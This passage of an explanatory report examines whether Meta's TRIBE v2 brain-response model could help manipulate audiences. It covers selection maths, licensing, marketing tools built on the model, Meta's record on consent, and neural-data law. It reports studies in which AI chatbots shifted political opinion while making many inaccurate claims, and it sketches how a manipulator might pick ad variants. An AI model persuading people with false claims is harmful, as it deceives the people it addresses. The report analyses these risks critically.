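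Three new volunteers read these sentences in the scanner, mixed with ordinary ones. The network's response was 85.7% higher for sentences chosen to drive it than for ordinary sentences, and 97.5% lower for those chosen to suppress it. When four other people read the sentences in blocks of one kind, the differences were smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%. Across all 1,500 sentences, the predictions had a fairly modest correlation of 0.43 with the new volunteers' averaged responses, but this was enough to pick out groups of sentences with very different effects.

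This is good evidence that someone can select content by predicted brain response and get the intended response from strangers, but it isn't evidence that the content would influence them. A political slogan chosen for the strongest predicted response would be close to gibberish. The sentences that drove the network included "Turin loves me not, nor will," while those that suppressed it included "We were sitting on the couch." Surprising, ungrammatical and implausible sentences tended to produce stronger responses, presumably because the brain had to work harder to make sense of them.

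### What picking the best of 100 would gain

How much a manipulator gains depends on r, the correlation between a variant's score and its real effect on people. Suppose both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. Then

effect = r × score + everything the score misses.

The highest score among 100 variants is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If r is the correlation between the scores and the variants' actual effects, the top-scoring variant has an expected gain of about 2.5 × r standard deviations over a typical one, because the part of the effect that the score doesn't predict averages out to zero. The gain is 0.25 standard deviations if r is 0.1 and 0.75 if r is 0.3.

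| Number of variants | Average best score | Gain if r = 0.1 | Gain if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.39 | 1.16 |

Making more variants soon stops helping much. Going from 100 to 10,000 raises the gain by only about half, while tripling r triples it.

Suppose the variants of a typical advertisement differ in the share of viewers whose votes they change, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Among ten million viewers, the variant predicted to be best out of 100 would change about 5,000 more votes than one picked at random if r is 0.1, and 15,000 more if r is 0.3. That could decide a close election, although an opposing campaign could use the same free model and cancel some of the advantage. Any single choice would also be unreliable, since the chosen variant would beat a random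 one only about 57% of the time if r is 0.1 and 71% if r is 0.3.

Nobody appears to have measured how well scores based on TRIBE v2's predictions correlate with persuasion. The figure of about 0.4 that d'Ascoli and colleagues reported describes how closely predicted brain signals follow recorded ones. A model could predict the brain perfectly and still produce scores with zero correlation with persuasion, if those scores used a part of the response that had nothing to do with how people vote.

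The closest evidence comes from Sahu and Pandey's YouTube test, which makes correlations above about 0.14 with replays unlikely. Earlier research had linked an audience's preferences to how similarly its members' brains respond, so they also built separate encoding models for four people and measured how closely the predictions agreed from second to second. That agreement had a correlation of −0.04 with replays. In another test, TRIBE v2's video features were faintly linked to which moments within a video people replayed, but its predicted brain responses were not. Someone looking for gripping moments might do better to use the video features without predicting brain responses. Replays don't measure persuasion, though, so the correlation with persuasion could be higher or lower.

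A platform can get a useful r without a brain model by showing the variants to users and counting clicks. At the invented click rates from the earlier comparison, showing each of the 100 variants about 245 times, or 24,500 showings in all, would give an r of 0.3 for clicks.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested a similar selection method on real people. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a chatbot's reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest score. With openly available models, this raised the average change in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. A small model that had moved people by about 6 points moved them by about 9 with this method, as much as a far larger commercial model.

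The average gain was only 0.63 points with the leading commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar. The researchers think the scorer would help more if the drafts used different strategies. They trained their scorer directly on changes of opinion, but nobody trained TRIBE v2 to predict persuasion, so a score based on its predictions of blood oxygen starts with a large disadvantage.

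### When the search finds the model's mistakes

The formula for the best of 100 assumes that the relationship between score and effect stays the same at higher scores. An extensive search for the highest score can break that relationship, because it picks out clips that the model scores too high as well as clips that people would respond to strongly. The less the clips resemble the films and podcasts TRIBE v2 was trained on, the larger the model's errors can be.

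In Strawa's audit, a silent soundtrack affected TRIBE v2's predictions. If adding one raised a clip's score, an editing program that relied on those predictions might do so and report an improvement, even though the audience would see and hear exactly the same clip.

Tuckute and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they used a program to rewrite sentences by gradient ascent instead of choosing existing ones. The rewritten sentences meant to increase activity in the language network still did so, by 57%, but those meant to suppress it failed. Many resembled word lists, which the model had never seen in training, and the researchers think this is the most likely reason for the failure.

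A careful manipulator could reduce the problem by searching only among natural-looking clips, requiring similar predictions from several different models, and testing the remaining clips on a few hundred people. These precautions would also limit the search. The choice of clips would then depend partly on the test audience, and if its reactions differed from the brain score, the manipulator would have good reason to trust the audience over the score.

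### Whether the audience would notice

Viewers see only the winning version of an advertisement, so they cannot compare it with the 99 that lost. They also cannot tell from a clip that someone chose it with a brain model. The same is true of any advertisement that a company has tested on a focus group. Secrecy matters only when it hides what is swaying viewers. If they notice that frightening music is making them anxious, they can allow for its effect without knowing how the editor chose it.

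A general warning may be enough to make people more careful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which chatbots argued against participants' views on housing and other political topics. Some participants first read a short notice that AI models can present information selectively and that people can instruct them to persuade. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference, and the warnings did not significantly reduce their trust in AI in general.

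It is uncertain whether such a warning would work for a tuned video. People talking to a chatbot can question its claims, but a video may work through pace and music without claiming anything. The participants also read the warning just before a single conversation, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may watch hundreds of clips in an evening and would soon stop reading a label that appeared on all of them. Noticing the manipulation may not be enough either, since a teenager can know that an app is keeping her up late and still keep watching.

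### What AI persuades people to do without a brain model

Chatbots already change people's minds measurably through text alone. Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. When simply told to be persuasive, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. When told to focus on facts and evidence, they moved it by 10.6 points. At least a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

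These experiments also included a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, which is closer to an advertisement than a conversation is. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. This small gain supports part of the worry about TRIBE v2, because it suggests that a manipulator who can predict only the average person's response loses little.

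*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who argue professionally or competitively, across 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight hours preparing. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

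Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought, in two experiments with 14,779 people altogether. In the second, a conversation with AI made participants 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. But across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few versions the true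 figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Even a score that accurately predicted changes of opinion might therefore be a poor guide to what people would do.

Most of this persuasion does not look like manipulation, since the chatbots gave people claims they could check, but many of those claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 62% of claims by a newer version of GPT-4o were accurate when they told it to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of methods they estimated would be most persuasive, which moved opinion by 15.9 points, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. On Klenk's account, a campaign that used such a system without caring whether its claims were true would be manipulating voters. If it knew the claims were false, it would be deceiving them. The falsehoods may not have been necessary,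 since instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

The main limit on chatbots is that people have to talk to them. Participants in these studies were paid, and few voters would choose to spend ten minutes discussing housing policy with a campaign's software. But billions of people already watch short videos for pleasure, so a manipulator could use predicted brain responses to make videos that attract attention, and leave the persuading to a chatbot. TRIBE v2 would then only have to predict what people watch, which is easier than predicting how they vote. It is also the task for which platforms have the most data of their own.

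## Who could use the model commercially, and what Meta says

Meta released TRIBE v2 under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC 4.0. Anyone may copy, change and share the model free of charge if they credit Meta and don't use it commercially. Whether a use is commercial depends on its main purpose, not on who the user is. A scientist at an advertising agency could run the model for a published study, but a freelancer could not charge a client for scoring an advertisement with it.

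Many uses are harder to classify. Ethan rewrites passages that the model predicts will produce little brain activity, and his video is on the website of Mixpeek, which offers software for searching video and other media. If he edits clips to attract customers, that looks commercial even though nobody pays to watch them.

The licence is also a poor safeguard against political manipulation, because it restricts making money from the model rather than using it to influence people. A volunteer campaign could probably use TRIBE v2 to pick its most frightening advertisement without breaking the licence, while a consultancy doing the same job for a fee probably could not. To process text, users must also request separate access to Meta's Llama 3.2, as Brain Encoding Response Generator explains. Llama's terms forbid using it for disinformation, but they don't rule out a frightening advertisement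 that is true.

### Why the licence does not bind Meta

Meta owns the model, so it doesn't need a licence to use it. It could put the model into its advertising systems, or sell other companies the right to use it commercially, without breaching the licence. The brain recordings might be subject to other restrictions, because the research groups that made them released them on their own terms.

Xpert.Digital, an industry blog, calls the licence a "hinge" in a strategy that leads back to advertising. It argues that researchers and agencies will use the model to improve their content, much of which will then appear on Meta's platforms and make them more valuable. Meta had revenue of $200.9 billion in 2025, so even a small percentage increase would be worth a lot. But Meta's rivals would benefit too, since one tool built on TRIBE v2 accepts TikTok links and another accepts YouTube videos. The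 argument also depends on the model improving content, which nobody has shown it does.

### Enforcing it after the release

Only the copyright owner can enforce the licence, so people manipulated with the model could not use the licence to complain. Someone who breaks the terms automatically loses the right to use the model, but regains it by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it. Meta can sue, or ask Hugging Face, the website that hosts the weights, to take down a public tool.

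Meta cannot recall the model. Permission to use it is irrevocable for people who keep to the terms, and copies have already spread. A developer called eugenehp converted the weights for use with software written in the programming language Rust and posted the result, describing it as bit-for-bit equivalent to the original.

Private use is almost impossible to detect. An agency could score fifty drafts of an advertisement on its own computer and publish the one that scored best, and nothing in the published version would show that the agency had used the model. Meta's legal position is also uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, which are produced by an automatic process rather than a person's creative choices.

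A company could avoid the licence by training its own version, which takes about two days on rented hardware. The runner-up in the 2025 Algonauts competition came within 0.005 of the first TRIBE's score, so Meta is not alone in having the expertise. The licence will mostly deter established companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

### The tools outsiders built

Four days after the release, *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO Tool* (Yesilyurt, 2026) presented NeuralSEO, a tool for search-engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting web pages to appear higher in search results. Given a search term, the tool uses Google's Gemini to write 10 to 20 possible page titles, runs each through TRIBE v2 and ranks them by predicted clicks. It also scores an opening paragraph out of 100 and rates the parts of a screenshot, such as the headline and the text beneath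 it, for "neural attention".

In its scores, NeuralSEO treats activity in frontal attention networks as a sign that readers will stay on a page, and a spatially complex pattern of activity as a sign that an expert wrote it. Neither assumption follows from TRIBE v2's training, which involved no clicks or judgements of expertise. The model also receives each title as synthetic speech, whereas someone looking at search results takes in several titles at a glance. The screenshot tool, which Yesilyurt compares to eye-tracking, runs each part of the page through the model separately, so its scores can't reflect how the parts compete for attention.

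Yesilyurt calls the tool experimental and its scores "directional signals", and the page carries a notice that it is for non-commercial use only. But he gives no comparison with real clicks or search rankings. Someone in his line of work could fairly easily take a few hundred old titles with known click rates and check whether the tool ranked them better than chance.

NeuralPrint is more restrained. It accepts video, audio or text and returns a map of predicted brain activity, with a timeline and a breakdown by region. Its *Documentation* warns that the model does not represent behaviour or decisions, and recommends it only for experiments on passive perception. Because NeuralPrint doesn't turn the map into a sales forecast, its output should be about as accurate as TRIBE v2's. But the documentation goes too far in promising reliable predictions for any everyday video, audio or text, given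 the model's poor results in Strawa's tests of basic vision and hearing.

Other developers promise much more. NeuroPeer's *Predict how brains respond to your content* offers 20 measures of a video in about seven minutes. One, the "Hook Score", is supposed to predict whether people will stop scrolling by comparing activity in the nucleus accumbens and the anterior insula during the first three seconds. NeuroPeer cites the YouTube experiment by Tong and colleagues for this. But the public model covers only the cortex, which doesn't include the nucleus accumbens. At best, the score could use cortical activity that tends to accompany accumbens activity, and someone would have to show that this works.

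The amygdala raises the same difficulty. NeuroPeer lists it as part of an emotion score. *See what your audience feels*, the website of another tool, says the amygdala makes content "memorable and shareable", though the tool maps only the cortex. The site also promises users "an unfair advantage in the attention economy". NeuroPeer is more candid, acknowledging in its *Technical Manifesto* that the marketing measures are its own interpretation of TRIBE v2's output. Its scientific case for them relies on experiments in which Falk, Genevsky and their colleagues scanned real people.

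*Ad Brain Scorer* gives the clearest account of its arithmetic. It sorts the points on the cortex into seven categories, such as language comprehension and social cognition, and compares the predicted activity in each with the overall average. It then converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. If a is the activity in a category, and μ and σ are the overall mean and standard deviation, the usual formula is

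score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − μ)/σ)),

which gives 0.5 for average activity. The page advises users to compare advertisements with each other. However, if the tool calculates μ and σ from one advertisement at a time, doubling the predicted response across the whole brain would leave every score unchanged. A gripping advertisement and a dull one could then get identical marks.

*TRIBE2* combines its predictions into five brain zones and one engagement signal, which are meant to show where a video loses viewers. Sahu and Pandey tested similar summaries, for the whole cortex and for five networks, against YouTube replays and found no reliable link. *TRIBE2* does warn that the delay in the BOLD signal makes each timestamp approximate.

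Brainalyse delivers its scores for attention, emotion and memory as a PDF report. Its listing on Product Hunt, a website for new products, describes it as "Powered by meta". Meta supplied the underlying model, but the licence does not give anyone the right to suggest that Meta endorses a product.

No published test appears to show that any of these tools can predict clicks, viewing time or sales. For now, they are more likely to mislead their own users than to manipulate the public. A small business might drop a good advertisement because of a meaningless low score and never discover the mistake.

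### Why marketers are interested

Price is a large part of TRIBE v2's appeal. According to Al Bayan's *كيف تحول "التنبؤ" إلى ترند في صناعة المحتوى؟* (2026), an Arabic-language article on prediction as a trend among content creators, a conventional neuromarketing study costs $15,000 to $150,000 and takes several weeks with 20 to 40 participants. TRIBE v2 can process a clip of 30 to 60 seconds in about two minutes on one graphics card. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because a conventional study measures people's responses and TRIBE v2 only estimates them.

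Al Bayan's article says that TRIBE v2 does not read private thoughts. It raises the concern that content creators could test, before publication, whether their material triggers emotions such as fear, curiosity and anger. The existing tools do offer scores with names like these, although a score labelled "emotion" does not necessarily measure emotion.

Some marketers have taken advice from the research paper without running the model. Kole, who writes The Keyword's newsletter and runs an advertising start-up, told readers to combine video, sound and text, claiming that the brain reacts 50% more strongly to all three. In the paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that using all three inputs made their predictions up to 50% more accurate in one part of the brain, a figure that does not measure how strongly viewers react.

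Kole also recommended putting the most exciting moment early because the brain takes about five seconds to reach its peak response. That delay occurs because blood flow lags behind nerve cell activity, and viewers see the exciting moment long before the peak. The advice may still be good, but it doesn't follow from the brain data.

### The case for distrusting Meta

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. They wanted to know whether emotions spread through people's posts.

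Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. For some users, it hid each positive post from the feed with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. It did the same with negative posts for others, and hid a similar share of posts at random for control groups. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

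People who saw fewer positive posts used 0.1 percentage points fewer positive words and 0.04 points more negative ones. Hiding negative posts led people to use 0.07 points fewer negative words and 0.06 points more positive ones. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in a friend. Kramer and his co-authors argued that the effects still mattered at Facebook's scale, where even a much smaller effect could mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

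The experiment is weak evidence that Facebook could control people's moods, since it measured their words rather than their feelings and barely changed the words. It is better evidence of the company's attitude to consent, because the paper treated acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern about this. Kramer apologised for the way the paper described the research and for any anxiety it caused.

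In May 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked 23-page document in which Facebook executives told an advertiser that the company could detect from young people's activity when they felt stressed, insecure or in need of a confidence boost. The document reportedly covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, some as young as 14.

Facebook called the report misleading. It said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, combined data and was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also admitted that the work had not gone through its normal review. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had shared such information with advertisers. Meta said her testimony was "divorced from reality". The public evidence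 does not settle who is right, but a company with no interest in selling ads based on mood would have had little reason to prepare the document.

More recent cases concern Meta's use of new kinds of data and its treatment of users who are harmed. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that from 16 December 2025 Meta would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their advertisements and recommendations. The Media Leader, an advertising trade publication, reports that US courts found in 2026 that Meta had designed harmfully addictive platforms and misled users about safety. It also cites a Reuters report that 10% of Meta's 2024 turnover came from advertisements for scams and fraud. Meta disputed that figure, but a spokesperson conceded that the share might have been 3% to 4%.

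In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement with US states over teenagers' use of its platforms. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's teen settlement borrows tobacco's structure and tobacco's flaws*, closely compares the settlement's terms with those American tobacco companies signed in 1998.

The newsletter writer samanthamaeer points out in *What a Difference a Day Makes* that Meta announced TRIBE v2 the day after court rulings against it in March. The timing proves nothing, because the research began in 2025 or earlier. The findings about addictive design are more relevant, because they suggest that Meta might well use an effective tool for keeping people watching if it had one.

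### The dispute over Muse

Muse is a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. It can answer emails, fill in forms and make purchases, so it becomes more useful as people give it access to more of their lives. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, reports in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that many people wondered whether the agent was another attempt to gather personal data. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?* that a publicity campaign accompanied the launch to reassure users despite many past cases of data misuse.

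*Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* (Fried, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August that people should have a fully private mode for personal agents, in which even Meta could not see their information. Each Muse user gets a separate virtual computer, and in September Meta said it would soon offer an option to block its own access. Meta also plans to earn money from Muse through subscriptions and a small transaction fee, so the agent won't supply the same data for targeted advertising as Meta's other services do.

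The protections have gaps. Fried reports that Meta can use conversations with Muse to train its models unless the user opts out, and that some of the new safeguards don't apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram. A fee on transactions also gives Meta an interest in getting people to buy things.

Meta's promises about Muse cover what people tell an assistant, so even if Meta keeps them all, they do little to address the fear that TRIBE v2 could be used for manipulation. TRIBE v2 can predict the brain's response to a video from the clip alone. Someone could have completely private conversations with Muse and still see an Instagram feed full of videos chosen by predicted brain response.

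### How Meta's researchers describe the work

In its announcement, Meta AI presents the model as useful for neuroscience, medicine and developing better AI systems, and does not mention advertising. Most of the paper concerns how well the model predicts scans and whether it reproduces the results of known experiments. Publishing the weights, the code and a detailed description would have made little sense if Meta had wanted to build an advertising tool in secret.

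Jean-Rémi King described his team's work in StarTalk's *Mindreading with Jean Rémi-King*, an interview that does not name TRIBE v2. He said that FAIR is organised like an academic laboratory and that his team studies what brains and AI systems have in common, partly to find out why children learn language from so few words. When asked what Meta wanted from this work, he replied, "I actually don't know why Meta hired me in the first place."

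King said his team works openly so the public can know what is possible. He thinks the risk to mental privacy is limited for now, mainly because brain signals are noisy even in the most expensive machines. Better AI cannot recover information that the scanner never picked up, and a magnet the size of an MRI scanner will not become a consumer product. He also said France does not allow companies to use brain data for marketing.

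These are good answers to the fear that Meta will read people's minds, but they don't address the fear of manipulation, because running TRIBE v2 on an advertisement doesn't require a scanner. King's remark about why Meta hired him suggests that executives have not given the team a commercial goal, but also that the researchers may not know what the company will eventually do with their work.

### Whether Meta uses TRIBE v2 in its products

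Meta appears to have made no public statement about using TRIBE v2 for advertising. There also seems to be no public evidence that any Meta product uses the model. About a week after the release, The Keyword wrote that Meta had not presented the model as an advertising tool or announced plans to add it to its advertising products. Kole suggested watching for a link with GEM, the Meta model that decides which advertisements users see.

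Meta would have enough computing power to score advertisements with TRIBE v2. It said in 2024 that advertisers had used its generative tools to make more than 15 million advertisements in a month. Even if each had been a short video that took two minutes to process, about 700 graphics processors running continuously could have scored them all in that month, which is a small number for a company of Meta's size. It is more doubtful whether the scores would improve on forecasts made from Meta's existing records of clicks and viewing.

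Outsiders would struggle to tell if Meta had tried it. The company tests many changes to its ranking systems without announcing them, and a brain-based score could be one of thousands of inputs. But Meta also publishes technical articles about its major advertising models, and a neuroscience model that noticeably raised revenue would be hard to keep secret for long. The lack of evidence therefore makes large-scale use doubtful but does not rule out an experiment. If Meta stated clearly that it does not use predicted brain responses to rank content or advertisements, regulators could at least hold it to that statement.

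### Whether Meta should have released the model

Releasing the model spread the capability and also let others check claims about it. Much of what is known about the model's weaknesses comes from outside researchers, who could study it because they had the weights. For example, Sahu and Pandey inspected the file, and Nasirzadeh Orang and While ran the chart experiment.

The same access made NeuralSEO and the other marketing tools possible. Sahu and Pandey acknowledge that a reliable predictor of which moments hold people's attention would help anyone making manipulative media, and that the software they published to test TRIBE v2 would work just as well for testing a better model. They released the software so that others could repeat the experiment, and they note that their negative result makes this particular method less worrying.

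Releasing TRIBE v2 openly looks like a better choice so far than limiting access to researchers who applied for it, because nobody has shown that the model helps to persuade people, and outside tests have already exposed several exaggerated claims. Restricting access would have slowed down marketers, but probably also independent researchers such as Strawa, and it would have let Meta choose its critics. Rival teams are also close behind, so the restriction might not have kept the technology scarce for long.

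That judgement could change with a later version. If a new model did predict what people watch or buy, Meta could not take it back after publishing the weights, so tests like Sahu and Pandey's should come before the release. Meta could also combine the fuller version described in the paper with its own records of what billions of users watch and click, and no one outside the company could test the result unless Meta published it.

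## What the law says about predicted brain responses and manipulation

Legislators wrote most rules on brain data with headsets and implants in mind, so the rules cover information that comes from measuring a nervous system. Meta trained TRIBE v2 on such measurements, but a marketer can run the finished model on a clip without measuring anyone. The volunteers who were scanned are therefore in a different legal position from people who watch an advertisement chosen with the model.

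### How American states define neural data

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so its rules on neural data come from the states. In June, the law firm Cooley's briefing *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) counted Vermont as the fifth state to classify neural data as sensitive, alongside categories such as genetic data. Delaware followed in September.

| State | In force from | Data inferred from other information | Main limit |
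|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Not mentioned | May cover only data used for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Excluded if inferred from "nonneural" information | Extra protection applies only when a company infers characteristics from the data |
| Montana | October 2025 | Excludes physical effects of neural activity, such as breathing rate | Binds only organisations that handle genetic data or sell genetic tests |
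| Connecticut | July 2026 | Not mentioned | Brain and spinal cord only |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Included if it reveals a sensitive category | Applies mainly to companies with data on at least 10,000 residents |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Not mentioned for neural data | Brain and spinal cord only |

California defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" and "not inferred from nonneural information". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1223* (2024), lists fMRI among the techniques that produce neural data, so an fMRI brain scan clearly counts. A prediction that TRIBE v2 makes from a clip fails both parts, because nobody has measured the viewer's nervous system and the clip is nonneural information.

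According to the committee's analysis, the exclusion exists because all human behaviour begins in the nervous system, so any measurement of a person could otherwise count as sensitive. The committee's examples of nonneural information are pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate.

Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that Connecticut's law has no such exclusion. Colorado's and Vermont's laws don't have one either. TRIBE v2's predictions probably still fall outside all three laws, because each requires someone to have measured a nervous system. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026) supports this narrow reading. It defines genetic data to include anything "extrapolated, derived, or inferred" from a person's genetic material, but its definition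 of neural data has no similar phrase. A court could reasonably conclude that legislators left the phrase out on purpose.

Montana's definition is looser because, as Victory quotes it, it covers "data associated with neural activity" as an alternative to measured data. A predicted brain response could arguably fit this wording. The exclusion for physical effects would not remove it, because the prediction is made from a film clip, which is not an effect of anyone's neural activity. But the law applies only to organisations that sell genetic tests directly to consumers or that collect, use or analyse genetic data, so it would cover few advertising agencies. Victory suspects that legislators carried over this limit by accident when they added brain data to an existing genetic privacy law.

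It is unclear how much of even the measured data Colorado law protects. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) treats neural data as a kind of biological data, which it defines as data used or intended "for identification purposes". Victory thinks this condition also applies to neural data, and doubts that the law would then cover much, since companies do not currently use brain recordings to identify people. The text also allows a wider reading, because a separate sentence includes neural data in biological data without repeating the condition, and the bill's opening declaration lists the two side by side.

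### The volunteers' scans

The recordings used to train TRIBE v2 came from measuring brains, as all these definitions require, but American state laws do little to protect the volunteers. They cover each state's residents as consumers, and Vermont's act exempts information from research that follows the federal rules on human subjects. Those rules do not normally require new consent when a scientist reuses recordings that cannot readily be traced to anyone.

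European law matters more because the team that built the model works in Paris. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers organisations established in the EU, wherever the people in their data live. It protects any information about an identifiable person, meaning someone whom others are reasonably likely to have the means to identify.

Whether a scan without a name passes this test is arguable. The specialists surveyed by Pernet and colleagues rated the likelihood of re-identifying someone from a raw fMRI recording at 2 out of 5. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. But if a hospital's files leaked, brain fingerprinting could connect a published recording to a named scan.

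If the scans are personal data, some may belong to the GDPR's special categories, which get stronger protection and include health data, genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Neural data is not on the list, and a scan of a healthy person watching *Friends* is a borderline case of health data. Either way, FAIR could rely on the GDPR's provisions for scientific research. These allow organisations to reuse data collected for another purpose, with safeguards, and limit the right to erasure where deletion would seriously impair the research. Meta would find it harder to rely on them if it used the same scans to improve its advertising.

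In France, Article 16-14 of the Civil Code also limits brain imaging to medical purposes, scientific research and some court-ordered expert evidence. Jean-Rémi King may have been referring to this rule when he said companies there cannot use brain data for marketing. The rule would prevent an agency from scanning viewers in Paris to test a commercial, but not from running the commercial through TRIBE v2, because that would not involve imaging anyone's brain.

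### A group prediction made from a clip

The GDPR and the state laws protect information about identifiable people. A map of how a typical brain responds to a film trailer is information about the trailer, so none of these laws gives a viewer rights over it.

But if a platform combines such predictions with someone's viewing history, as in the earlier example of Ana, California would treat the resulting profile as personal information, though still not as neural data. The state's general privacy law covers inferences a company uses to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes" and abilities. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see inferences a company has generated about them. Ana would therefore have some protection, though less than if the company had scanned her brain.

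A user would have more legal protection if the platform concluded that she was depressed. Vermont's act treats any data revealing a mental health condition as sensitive, however a company obtained it. The EU's highest court took a similar approach to the GDPR in a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials, who had to declare their partners' names for publication online. The court held that this information belonged in one of the GDPR's special categories because a partner's name could reveal an official's sexual orientation, even though the declarations did not mention it.

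Delaware has written this principle into its privacy law through HB 380, which its governor signed on 2 September 2026. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), inferences count as sensitive when companies use them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, and companies need consent to process sensitive data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* adds that people will be able to see the inferences a company has derived from their personal data.

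Delaware's law counts neural data as sensitive, so it could conceivably apply to a prediction of how Ana's own brain responds. A company would argue that a prediction cannot reveal a measurement that nobody made. Ana could answer that the prediction is meant to show what a scan would have shown. Courts have not been able to settle this because the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Even if Ana is right, the law would not cover a prediction for a group, which contains nothing about her.

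Vermont's definition of targeted advertising excludes ads based on what people do within a company's own website or app. Instagram could therefore use Ana's viewing on Instagram to choose her ads without this counting as targeted advertising, although the rules on sensitive data would still apply.

### A model fine-tuned on one person's scans

Someone who spends an hour in a scanner so that a company can fine-tune TRIBE v2 is much better protected. The scans are neural data, and in most of these states the company would need consent to use them. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports that Connecticut also restricts selling sensitive data or using it for targeted advertising without consent.

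Vermont will go further by limiting what a company can do after someone agrees. The use must be "reasonably necessary" for the purpose for which the data was collected, and accepting general terms of service does not count as consent. Suppose a start-up scans customers to recommend music that suits them. Cooley sees a credible argument that the start-up could also use their data to train its own AI and improve the same product, but the act does not address the point, so the answer may depend on the attorney general and the courts. The start-up could not ordinarily reuse the data for advertising insights. It might try telling customers at the outset that advertising is one of its purposes, but Cooley finds it much harder to say whether that would work and advises companies to consult a lawyer first. A small start-up might also be exempt, because the law applies only to companies that process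 sensitive data on at least 3,000 residents, process any personal data on at least 35,000, or offer the data of at least 3,000 for sale.

The personal model is harder to classify than the scans. Its weights come from measuring someone's brain, but each prediction also depends on a new clip that the person may never have seen. A company might argue that California excludes the prediction as information inferred from a nonneural source. Morrison Foerster called the term "nonneural information" unclear in *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2024). If that term includes conclusions that a company draws from brain recordings, the law firm warned, a headset maker could measure someone's emotional state and process the result without following the rules on neural data.

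Another California law from 2024, AB 1008, confirms that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. This makes it harder to argue that a personal model is just software. The GDPR leads to a similar result, because weights fitted to a customer's brain and stored under their name are information about an identifiable person.

Chile offers the clearest example of a court protecting brain data. Since 2021 its constitution has required the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and used it with a free account. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers and would not let him export them without a paid licence. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research.

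On 9 August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It held that using the recordings for research required specific consent, and that agreeing to the terms of service was not enough. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. A personal version of TRIBE v2 would contain information from one person's brain activity, so its owner would be in much the same position as Emotiv. But the ruling is little help to someone who sees an advertisement chosen with the public model, because that person has no recordings to delete.

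### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

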